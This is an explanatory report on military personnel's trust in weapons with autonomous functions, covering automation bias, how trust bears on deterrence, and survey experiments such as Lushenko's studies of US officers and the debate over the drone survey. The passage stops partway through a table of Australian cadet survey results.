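# Military trust in weapons with autonomous functions and the deterrence effects of human-machine teaming

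## What trust, reliance and deterrence mean for weapons with autonomous functions

A weapon has an autonomous function when it performs a task, such as identifying or engaging a target, without further human input after a person activates it. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several that have been in service for decades: the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range; the US Navy's Aegis combat system; the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system; and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which seek out and destroy enemy radars.

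Human-machine teaming is the broader arrangement in which people and machines share a military task and the machine makes some of the decisions or takes some of the actions. How well it works depends partly on how much operators trust the machine. An operator who distrusts it may leave it switched off, and one who trusts it too readily may fire on a friendly aircraft. An adversary deciding whether to attack has reason to consider both possibilities. The terms for discussing this come from engineering psychology, which studies people who operate machines, and deterrence theory, which mostly studies governments.

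### Who identifies, who fires

Patriot is a useful example because its crew can choose how much of the job the software does. When the radar detects an object in the air, the system opens a record of it, called a "track". The object must then be identified as friend, unknown or hostile before the decision to fire or hold. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the available modes. In manual identification, an operator identifies the object from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a friend-or-foe radio query. In automatic identification, the software does this from the same evidence. In semi-automatic engagement, the software picks out and ranks the threats, and an operator gives the order to fire. In automatic engagement, the system fires by itself at anything that meets its preset parameters, though an operator can halt it. Aegis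 has much the same settings under other names.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes only two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*, semi-automatic and automatic. If the operator does nothing, the system launches a missile in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. The argument for automatic mode is that a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to take part in each step. Its drawback, according to Hawley, is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can steer the engagement logic.

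People usually describe the operator's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop selects or approves the target before the weapon attacks it. A human on the loop supervises and can stop an engagement the machine has chosen. A human off the loop (many writers say "out of the loop") plays no part between activation and strike. The Department of Defense sets out its own categories in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the loop terms.

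| Operator's position | Pentagon category | Example | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | The weapon does not fire |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Patriot in automatic mode | The weapon fires |
| Off the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Harpy, arguably | The weapon attacks |

The loop terms are less stable than they appear in the table. According to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, which is roughly what "on the loop" means now. The Council objects that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further from the machine.

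The directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input, even though someone is watching. The same Patriot battery can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how a switch is set. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes a similar point about the Altius drone. Its manufacturer, Anduril, markets it as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly fly the whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Users may not let a weapon do everything it can, and outsiders can usually see only its capabilities.

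These definitions may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, with annual reviews after that.

### Advice and engagement

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects, but does not engage targets itself. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which individual targets or which "specific target group" to attack, even if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, brings them to the operator's attention, ranks the selected ones and times the shot. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

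Some cases fall between the two. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets in any useful sense.

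*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects to the distinction for a different reason. It argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones will soon be able to select and engage targets without an operator, and should then count as an autonomous weapon too, although most people picture such a weapon as a drone or a munition. That seems right for software that acts on its own choices, but the distinction still holds for software that waits for a person's approval.

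*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece in Military Times, argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because attention drifts and skills decay when there is almost nothing to do. Hawley takes a similar view of Patriot, arguing that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) name three things operators need for their control to be meaningful: an understanding of how the system reaches its targeting decisions and where it tends to go wrong, enough knowledge of the situation around them, and the ability to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. The third depends on the operator's attitude as well as on the equipment.

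### Trust, reliance and the ways to be wrong

Trust is the willingness to use a system because one expects it to perform reliably. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, namely what a person does with the system's output, so measuring it requires observing that person's choices.

Operators' trust in a machine does not always determine whether they rely on it. An operator with serious doubts may still fire on the machine's recommendation because a missile is seconds away, or because standing orders make automatic mode the default. Another may trust the machine but overrule it because the rules of engagement require a second source. Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on over-reliance into the user, the technical design and the organisation, and only some of these work by changing what the operator believes about the machine.

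Suppose the machine labels a track hostile. The label is right or wrong, and the crew follows it or rejects it.

| | Crew follows the advice | Crew rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance: the crew shoots down an attacking missile | Under-reliance: the crew holds fire and the missile hits |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the crew shoots down an airliner | Correct override: the crew holds fire and the airliner passes |

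Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong instruction, as the crew does when it fires on the airliner. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Omissions fit the same cell of the table if one treats silence as a kind of advice that nothing is there, which the crew follows. Omissions are harder to notice because no recommendation appears on the screen for anyone to question.

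The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, is algorithm aversion. Misuse and disuse are wider terms that cover how people use automation over time, not only how they respond to a single recommendation. Misuse means relying on automation where one should not, for instance running an air-defence battery in automatic mode in crowded airspace that its software handles poorly. Disuse means leaving automation unused where it would help. It includes a unit that never switches the system on, even though the unit commits no errors of commission and rejects no advice.

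Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. The situation matters because the proportion of tracks that are hostile affects how often a "hostile" label is right, even when the classifier's accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 95 per cent of harmless ones. On a quiet day, 20 of 2,000 tracks are hostile. The classifier flags 19 of them, along with 5 per cent of the 1,980 harmless tracks, which is 99. A "hostile" label is therefore right 19 times out of 118, or about 16 per cent of the time. During a large raid, 1,000 of the 2,000 tracks are hostile. The classifier flags 950 of them and 50 harmless ones, so the label is right 95 per cent of the time. A crew that trusted "hostile" labels equally on both days would be badly wrong on one of them.

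How far a crew should rely on the machine also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. On the quiet day, the odds are about five to one against a "hostile" label being correct. If the crew has nothing else to go on, firing makes sense only if letting an attacker through would be more than five times as bad as destroying something harmless. Two crews who trust the label equally could still act differently if one is guarding a city and the other an empty runway. A single bad outcome does not prove that trust was too high, because even a crew with perfectly calibrated trust cannot always tell when the machine is wrong and will sometimes follow wrong advice.

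### Deterrence and what trust does to it

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, either by denial or by punishment. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, while punishment means threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. Patriot batteries around an airfield contribute to denial. Nuclear retaliation is the standard case of punishment. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, describe mutually assured destruction as a condition in which each side recognises that both could inflict unacceptable damage in response to a nuclear attack. Many weapons can serve either purpose. Armed drones, for example, might stop an invasion force at the border or strike bases in the invader's own country.

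Deterrence by denial and by punishment both depend on credibility, which is the adversary's belief that the other side has the means and the will to carry out its threat. Doubts about denial mostly concern the means, specifically whether the defence will work when needed. Punishment raises a further doubt about will, because a government must choose to retaliate and accept losses of its own after the harm has already happened.

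Reassurance is the adversary's belief that it will be left alone if it holds back. It gets less attention than credibility, but a threat does not deter without it. The threat "attack and we will strike you" gives an adversary no reason to hold back if it expects to be struck anyway. In formal deterrence theory, credible threats lower the value of attacking, and reassurance raises the value of not attacking.

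Trust matters at both points. *The System and the Singularity*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes the dilemma for soldiers, who leave an automated system unused if they distrust it, even after the army has paid to field it, but lose the ability or inclination to second-guess it if they trust it. Both outcomes affect deterrence.

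A force that distrusts its machines may not use the capability it advertises. If a government announces that automated defences will stop any missile attack, but crews keep the system in its slowest mode or commanders require so many approvals that it fires too late, the real defence is weaker than the announced one. Something similar happened to Patriot in Iraq in 2003, when friendly-fire losses led the US Air Force to withdraw the batteries' authority to fire on their own decision. Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so hidden distrust weakens it only when the adversary learns of it, for example from an exercise or an officer, or attacks anyway and meets less resistance than the government promised.

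A force that trusts its machines too much may strike by mistake. For example, the software misreads a track, the crew approves the shot or fails to stop it, and the adversary loses an aircraft. To the adversary, the mistake can look exactly like a deliberate attack. If it retaliates, the result is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through actions that nobody intended to have that effect. Horowitz and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know about. They call it accidental escalation when the act itself results from a malfunction, human error or incomplete control of one's forces. They say automation bias, together with the pressure to fight at machine speed, could make unintended escalation more likely. Over-trust also weakens reassurance, because an adversary that expects to lose aircraft to the other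 side's errors gains less by holding back and may prefer to shoot first in a crisis.

Simply raising or lowering trust therefore cannot solve both problems, since easing one tends to worsen the other. Better calibrated trust could ease both. But both links depend on how crews use the machine. An officer who says in a survey that autonomous weapons are untrustworthy affects deterrence only if units leave those weapons switched off, or if the adversary reads the survey and expects them to.

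## Survey experiments on what makes senior US officers trust AI in war

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a survey experiment to study which features of a military AI system make senior US officers trust it more or less. A survey experiment describes a specific system, varies the description at random and compares the answers. Answers to a general question about trust in military AI are hard to interpret, because one officer may picture a drone that relays radio messages and another a drone that picks its own targets. They also don't show what would change an officer's mind.

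Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran the experiment in October 2023 at that college in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers, and they will have some say in how it develops new technology and trains people to use it. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's January 2024 article on the same experiment for the Modern War Institute, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings between them. Lushenko used a convenience sample, surveying officers who were within reach instead of drawing them at random from the whole force.

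### How a conjoint experiment works

The method is a conjoint experiment, which market researchers commonly use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Respondents read a series of descriptions, called profiles. Each profile in this experiment covered the same nine features, and a computer set each one at random.

An officer might read about an airborne system that carries out strikes with maximum precision and full autonomy. The system kills 20–22 civilians, saves 200–220 US soldiers and makes a high contribution to the mission. No regulation governs it, and China has adopted it too. The officer then rated the system from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). Each officer rated nine profiles, with all nine features redrawn for each one.

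Because the features are drawn at random, the profiles with full autonomy resemble the others, on average, in everything except autonomy, including the share of strikes and the number of civilian deaths. If officers rate them lower, autonomy is the likely reason. The experiment estimates how much each feature matters on average. It reveals little about any single profile, because there are thousands of possible combinations, far more than 800 ratings can cover.

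Lushenko converted the ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, so the neutral rating of 3 became 0.5 and one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

The results come as two statistics. A marginal mean is the average rating of all the profiles that share a setting, which was 0.59 for full autonomy and 0.68 for mixed human-machine control. An average marginal component effect is the change in the rating when one feature switches from a chosen baseline to another setting, averaged over all the other features. With mixed control as the baseline, the effect of full autonomy is 0.59 minus 0.68, or −0.09, a little over a third of a step on the five-point scale.

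These officers rated their trust in the system, so an effect of −0.09 may reflect small changes in many officers' ratings or large changes in a few. It does not mean that nine in every hundred switched from trust to distrust. Lushenko describes the effects as changes in the probability that an officer trusts the system, but that reading suits experiments in which people answer yes or no.

The levels of autonomy and precision follow an earlier survey of the US public by Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), reported in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*. In that survey, full autonomy meant no human in the loop, manual operation meant no autonomy, and mixed control meant control could switch between the person and the machine, much as a Patriot crew can change modes. Maximum precision meant the system was correct 99 per cent of the time, substantial precision 90 per cent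 and moderate precision 85 per cent.

### What raised and lowered trust

The table gives the main results. The last column shows the average rating for the setting in the third column.

| Feature | Baseline | Compared with | Effect on trust | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | Highest toll | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Mixed control | Full autonomy | −0.09 | 0.59 |
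| Regulation | None | International | +0.09 | 0.67 |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection | +0.07 | 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High | +0.05 | 0.67 |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2 | Next level up | +0.04, not significant | – |
| Platform | Airborne | Ground or space | No clear effect | About 0.65 |
| Other adopters | Saudi Arabia | China, Russia, France, Turkey or Israel | No clear effect | About 0.65 |

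Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. The fall of 0.31 is about one and a quarter steps on the five-point scale, and it implies that systems with the lowest toll averaged around 0.78. More than 20–22 civilian deaths lowered trust however much the system contributed to the mission. Saving soldiers raised trust, but officers typically trusted a system only if it made a high contribution to the mission and saved more than 200–220 soldiers. In written comments, several officers weighed civilian deaths against soldiers saved. One distrusted any system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save two soldiers at most, but would accept civilian deaths if they saved at least as many US soldiers.

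Lushenko takes this as evidence against scholars such as Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that remote weapons erode moral restraint. The finding shows that the officers cared about civilian deaths when a scenario stated the number. It is weaker evidence about restraint in war, where a commander has only an estimate of the death toll and may have reasons to believe a low estimate.

Precision and autonomy affected the officers' trust about equally. Average trust rose from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.62 at substantial and 0.70 at maximum, so most of the gain came from the last step. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable. If the officers saw the same percentages as the public did, only the maximum setting would meet that standard. The officers trusted systems with mixed autonomy most, followed by manual systems and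 then fully autonomous ones.

The public cared less about autonomy than the officers did. On the same 0 to 1 scale, the figures Kreps and colleagues report for 1,008 US adults work out to about −0.04 for moving from mixed control to full autonomy and about +0.09 for maximum precision. The officers reacted similarly to precision but more than twice as strongly to full autonomy. The comparison is rough because the public's ratings also covered cars, surgery, policing and social media, and the profiles they rated had only four features.

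Lushenko reports an interaction of −0.12 between full autonomy and strikes, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Lushenko writes of conditioning the level of autonomy on the purpose, which suggests that moving from mixed control to full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 in strike scenarios, compared with 0.09 on average. If so, the officers disliked full autonomy in most kinds of mission and only somewhat more in strikes. If the −0.12 is instead added to the average effect, they trusted fully autonomous strike systems far less than other fully autonomous systems.

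The officers' trust averaged 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, a difference too small to be statistically significant. They reacted to the absence of any regulation. Lushenko's summary is more specific than this result because it stresses international oversight, which one officer wrote was needed to ensure compliance with international law. Kreps and colleagues may have found no effect of regulation on the public because they varied who did the regulating and never offered a system without a regulator.

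Congressional approval had a larger estimated effect, at +0.14, but Lushenko did not vary it at random. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also tended to trust the AI more, which could be because approval reassures them or because some third attitude influences both answers.

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more when adversaries used it, because they would fear losing an arms race. Some officers wrote that adversaries' use made them trust it less, and one reasoned that China might already have developed countermeasures to a technology it had adopted. These opposite reactions may have cancelled out. The experiment could also easily have missed an effect as small as the one for mission contribution, because each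 of the six possible adopters appeared in only about 140 of the ratings.

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko concludes that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming. Yet most of the averages are on the trusting side of 0.5, the neutral point, including the one for full autonomy, which corresponds to about 3.4 on the five-point scale. Only the highest civilian toll pushed the average below neutral. These averages are not a good measure of officers' general trust in military AI, because they depend on the mix of profiles, in which terrible systems had the same weight as excellent ones. The differences between settings are more informative.

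### Adding the effects together

Adding the effects together gives an estimate of how officers would trade one feature against another. For a system with moderate precision and mixed control, full autonomy lowers trust by 0.09 and maximum precision raises it by 0.11, so making both changes leaves trust about the same, with a net change of +0.02.

If the system also causes the highest number of civilian deaths, its score falls by 0.31. Maximum precision (+0.11), international regulation (+0.09) and a high contribution to the mission (+0.05) are three of the most effective improvements, but together they raise the score by only 0.25. That leaves it 0.06 below the baseline, or about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale.

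Simple addition is only an approximation, partly because it assumes that each effect stays the same whatever the other features are, and the strike result suggests that it doesn't. If full autonomy has an effect of −0.12 in a strike, maximum precision no longer quite offsets it. The officers' comments point to a larger problem, which is that adding separate effects cannot capture judgments about ratios. An officer who compares civilian deaths with soldiers saved might give the same 20 deaths little weight when the system saves 200 soldiers and a lot when it saves two.

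The scale also has a top and a bottom, so an officer who already gives a system a 5 cannot rate it any higher after further improvements. Finally, each effect is an estimate with a margin of error, and adding four of them increases the error. The gaps of +0.02 and −0.06 are both small enough to be due to chance. The calculation supports the claim that a high civilian toll weighs about as much as three large improvements combined, but it does not establish that the toll outweighs them.

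### How far to believe the numbers

Lushenko registered the design in advance and checked for careless answers. The officers rated the same scenario before and after the nine main ones, and their two ratings agreed 87 per cent of the time. The results held when Lushenko adjusted for attention and for the time each officer took.

Some of the smaller effects are doubtful. Lushenko counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10 per cent of the time (p < .10), whereas many researchers use a 5 per cent threshold. The effects of using AI for protection instead of strikes (+0.05) and of congressional approval meet only the looser standard. The nine features allow at least 22 comparisons with a baseline, and if none of the features mattered, about two of those comparisons would pass the looser test by luck. The evidence for the effects of civilian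 deaths, maximum precision and full autonomy is much stronger, since chance alone would produce each effect at that size or larger less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Random combination also produces some strange profiles, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko acknowledges this and argues that it mimics the uncertainty of military planning, particularly with AI whose workings nobody can inspect. This is not very convincing, because not knowing how many people a strike will kill is different from being told that a radio relay has killed hundreds. Officers who saw such a profile may have made up an explanation or ignored the detail, and the averages include their ratings.

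A bigger difficulty is that the profiles told officers how the operations turned out. Lushenko, too, ties trust to expected reliability and separates it from judgements of whether a technology's use is legitimate. An officer who knows that a system killed hundreds of civilians doesn't have to predict the result of that operation, so a low rating could mean that the officer would not rely on the system or that the officer thought its use was wrong. Most officers would object to a weapon that killed many civilians every time, even though it would be perfectly predictable. The largest effect in the experiment may therefore reflect disapproval as much as distrust. The effects of precision and autonomy are easier to interpret as trust, because those attributes describe how the system works and not what it did.

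Lushenko notes that the survey could not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis. It also recorded attitudes at a single moment and did not observe how officers act on a machine's advice. Its ranking of concerns matches the result of an experiment that came closer to observing this, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a targeting system. The personnel were most averse to the algorithm's advice when collateral damage was high, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*.

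### Battlefield or war room

The 2026 article presents the experiment as a study of AI in strategic decision-making, where leaders debate whether and how to use force. The officers, however, read about a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" to fight an equally powerful enemy. The scenario specified whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, and whether it carried out strikes or gathered intelligence. That description sounds much more like a drone than like software that advises a president or a general on strategy.

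Lushenko's descriptions of the experiment have changed on this point. In the 2024 article, he describes the same officers as rating their trust in partnering with AI "on the battlefield".

Lushenko replies that officers' attitudes towards AI are probably similar across the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. Senior officers must connect battlefield operations to campaign plans and strategic aims such as deterrence, so they may apply the same criteria at each level. Lushenko adds that ground forces decide strategic outcomes in a large war, and cites research in which senior British officers considered similar factors for uses of AI at all three levels. He suggests that unconvinced scholars could rerun the survey with scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war.

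The reply is partly reasonable, since an officer who wants precision and human control in a drone may well want accuracy and human control in a planning tool. But the effects could differ greatly in size, because civilian deaths follow directly from a strike, whereas a planning tool contributes to them only through a long chain of human decisions. Lushenko also found in another experiment that officers' trust varies between battlefield and strategic uses. Until someone runs the survey with strategic scenarios, its results are best treated as evidence about AI on the battlefield.

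### Support without trust

The other experiment took place at the same two colleges in the same month. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, randomly divided officers into five groups. Four groups read about an AI-enhanced technology that varied in whether it made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a person or a machine oversaw it. The fifth group read a version that specified neither. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published the findings under the headline *AI and the future of warfare*.

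Lushenko uses a nickname for each of the four combinations.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur | Minotaur |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic | Singleton |

In minotaur warfare, the machine directs the people who fight. The name refers to the minotaur's bull's head on a human body, in contrast to the centaur, which is human from the waist up and a horse below.

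The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. They trusted singleton warfare least, rating it 18.8 per cent lower than the fifth group's rating, while trust in mosaic warfare was 10.5 per cent lower. The two differ only in who oversees the strategic decisions, so human oversight appears to have reduced their distrust.

Support for singleton warfare fell by 18.3 per cent, almost exactly as much as trust did, but the overall pattern of support was different. Of the four combinations, the officers supported minotaur warfare most, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expected such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which many senior leaders see as the key to defeating a major power.

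Kreps and colleagues had already found a similar gap between support and trust in the US public, which they called the "trust paradox". The name makes the gap sound larger than it was. For armed drones, support exceeded trust by 0.054 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. That average would result if one person in five rated support one step higher than trust and everyone else rated the two equally, so the gap doesn't require anyone to support a technology they actively distrust.

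It can be rational to support a technology without fully trusting it. A commander might doubt an automated air defence system but still want it because human crews would react too slowly to a missile raid. Kreps and colleagues found signs of such reasoning in a follow-up experiment. Four beliefs helped to explain the public's attitudes: that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, that it does some jobs more efficiently than people, that future safeguards will improve it, and that those who do not use it will miss out. But that analysis focused on social media moderation, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons.

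In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed why senior officers back capabilities that they do not trust. Lushenko said military culture has taught them to, because their superiors describe AI as a game-changing technology that the United States must adopt to stay ahead. This may be part of the explanation, but neither experiment tested it, and the public shows a similar gap even though civilians do not answer to military superiors.

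The two experiments' results also seem to conflict on whether international competition increases trust. In the five-group experiment, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more. In the conjoint experiment, naming an adversary as an adopter made no clear difference to trust. The conjoint result is better evidence about cause because Lushenko assigned the adopters at random. The link in the five-group experiment could exist because officers who are enthusiastic about AI both trust it and worry about falling behind.

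The four publications report two experiments, which are not fully independent because they drew on the same fairly small pool of officers. Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, is a reprint of the Modern War Institute article, and both describe the conjoint experiment that the 2026 article reports in full. All three report the same month, colleges and nine features, and some of the same officers' comments. The Bulletin article reports a separate experiment and refers to the conjoint as "another ongoing study". Both experiments recruited from the same two colleges in October 2023, so some officers may have taken part in both. Lushenko's surveys of cadets, including *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), used different respondents.

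The gap between support and trust, if it is real, matters because the two attitudes affect different decisions. Senior officers' support helps determine what a military buys and writes into its plans, while trust is more likely to affect how freely commanders let their units use the system. A wide gap could lead a force to advertise machines that it then holds back from use.

Lushenko asks whether officers might also support giving AI some control of nuclear weapons at the tactical level, even without trusting it. He admits that the idea may seem outlandish and says it needs far more testing. The experiment varied the level of decision-making and the type of oversight, but not the type of weapon, so it provides little reason to think that officers' support for minotaur warfare would extend to nuclear weapons.

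## Surveys and interviews on how trust differs by job, rank, service and country

Lushenko's two experiments sampled senior officers at two American war colleges. Other researchers have surveyed troops who direct air strikes, cadets, staff officers outside the United States and the general public. Their results are difficult to compare because some asked about trust, while others asked which aircraft people prefer, whether they would deploy alongside a robot, or whether a military use of AI is acceptable.

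### Troops who direct air strikes

The most disputed survey concerns drones flown by human pilots. In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 US joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets near friendly troops, and joint fires observers, who help them with targeting information. Macdonald and Schneider described various combat situations and asked whether respondents would prefer a crewed aircraft or an armed drone. They summarised the results in Foreign Affairs in December 2017 and published an academic article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in 2019.

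The preference for crewed aircraft was strongest when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, when almost 90 per cent chose one. The share was 63 per cent when both the aircrew and the troops on the ground were in danger. Controllers also said in interviews that they would take one crewed A-10, an attack aircraft popular with ground troops, over ten remotely piloted A-10s.

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, explain the results by separating confidence from trust. They use "confidence" to mean the belief that an unmanned aircraft can complete a mission, and "trust" to mean the willingness to use it for one. They could not find the point at which confidence becomes high enough to produce trust. Their survey measured preference, which is slightly different from both, since a controller could be willing to use manned and unmanned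 aircraft and still prefer one.

The first objection was that the respondents had little experience with drones. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, point out that before about 2010 few controllers outside special operations had worked with armed drones. (Howard had directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft in Iraq.) They compare the A-10 question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten horseless carriages. They also argue that the fear of friendly fire is misplaced, because they know of only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone hit US troops, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. They concede that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft.

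Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had studied what controllers believed and had taken no position on whether those beliefs were correct. They also checked whether experience with drones made a difference. On average, respondents had worked with drones in only 20 per cent of the strikes and other missions they had controlled. Those above the average were slightly more favourable to drones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .308). Among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, the shares preferring drones and having no preference both doubled, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = .115). These results neither confirm nor rule out Askonas and Howard's explanation. If few respondents had much experience with drones, the survey could have missed a real effect.

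A second group, Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), objected in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* that the survey did not match what happened in combat. The group includes several pilots of the Predator and Reaper, the main US armed drones. They report that over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes in the battle for Sirte, Libya, were "danger close", meaning close enough to put friendly troops at significant risk of injury, and that some hit within 25 metres of those troops. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes. The group argues that controllers pick whichever weapon suits the target, and that a Hellfire's small warhead suits an enemy in an alley better than a fighter's bomb does.

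These records are good evidence that controllers were willing to use drones near their own side, which is how Macdonald and Schneider define trust, but weaker evidence about whether they preferred drones to fighters. The Sirte figure is the share of Reaper strikes that were danger close, but testing preference would require the share of danger-close strikes that controllers gave to Reapers when a fighter was also available. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties in the region but made only about 7 per cent of its strikes in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2016. That gap could reflect reluctance to use them, or it could arise because drones carry less than fighters and often found targets for other aircraft to hit.

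The criticisms of the sample are more damaging. Joint fires observers are not certified to control air strikes, so some respondents were judging a choice that they do not make themselves. Roughly half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider also used a snowball sample, in which respondents refer researchers to other people, who may be like-minded friends. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for controllers as a whole. It is also old, and Anderson and colleagues argue that crews, training and tactics improved a great deal during the campaign against Islamic State. Macdonald and Schneider's reply, which appeared two months before this critique, does not address the strike records but acknowledges that the survey was a "snapshot" of its time.

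Paul Scharre, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2018), takes the troops' concerns seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. Drone pilots see a small area of the battlefield in sharp detail but not its surroundings, as if through a "soda straw". Scharre argues that better drones could solve many such problems.

Neither side's evidence is directly about autonomous functions. As Anderson and colleagues say, a controller who calls a Reaper talks by voice to a human pilot, just as with a fighter. The survey mainly measures whether troops trust a person who is far away and in no danger, not whether they would trust software to choose the target.

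### Cadets and senior officers

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that younger personnel trust military AI more than their seniors do because they grew up with computers. Lushenko said on the Army War College podcast that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare, in which machines direct the people who fight, about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. This implies that their trust does not follow automatically from their age. He said cadets could be "digital immigrants" as much as natives. He gave no figures in the podcast, and measuring the effect of training would require comparing cadets before and after it, or comparing trained cadets with untrained ones.

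Sparrow added that growing up with a technology may help people see which old fears about it were silly, or may make them too used to it to notice that some of those fears were right. So even if cadets did trust AI more than colonels, that would not show whose trust was better calibrated.

A gap in trust between cadets and senior officers would also be hard to attribute to generation, because war college students are older than cadets but also have more education and command experience, and many have deployed to combat. In the five-group experiment, Lushenko found that officers with more education trusted AI-enhanced weapons less.

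Cadets may not be typical of junior personnel either. In one experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong machine advice less often than the public did. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, later told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Most junior personnel are enlisted and do not attend an officer academy.

### Army, navy and air force in Australia

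The largest survey of cadets comes from Australia. In early 2019, Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They described four robots with increasing autonomy and asked how willing the cadets would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission".

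| What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|
| A human controls every function | 3.3 per cent unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Performs some preprogrammed functions independently | 6.0 per cent unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Makes preprogrammed decisions to use force in set areas | 51.7 per cent willing or somewhat willing |
| Applies force with full autonomy | 41.9 to 50 per cent unwilling or somewhat unwilling, depending on service |

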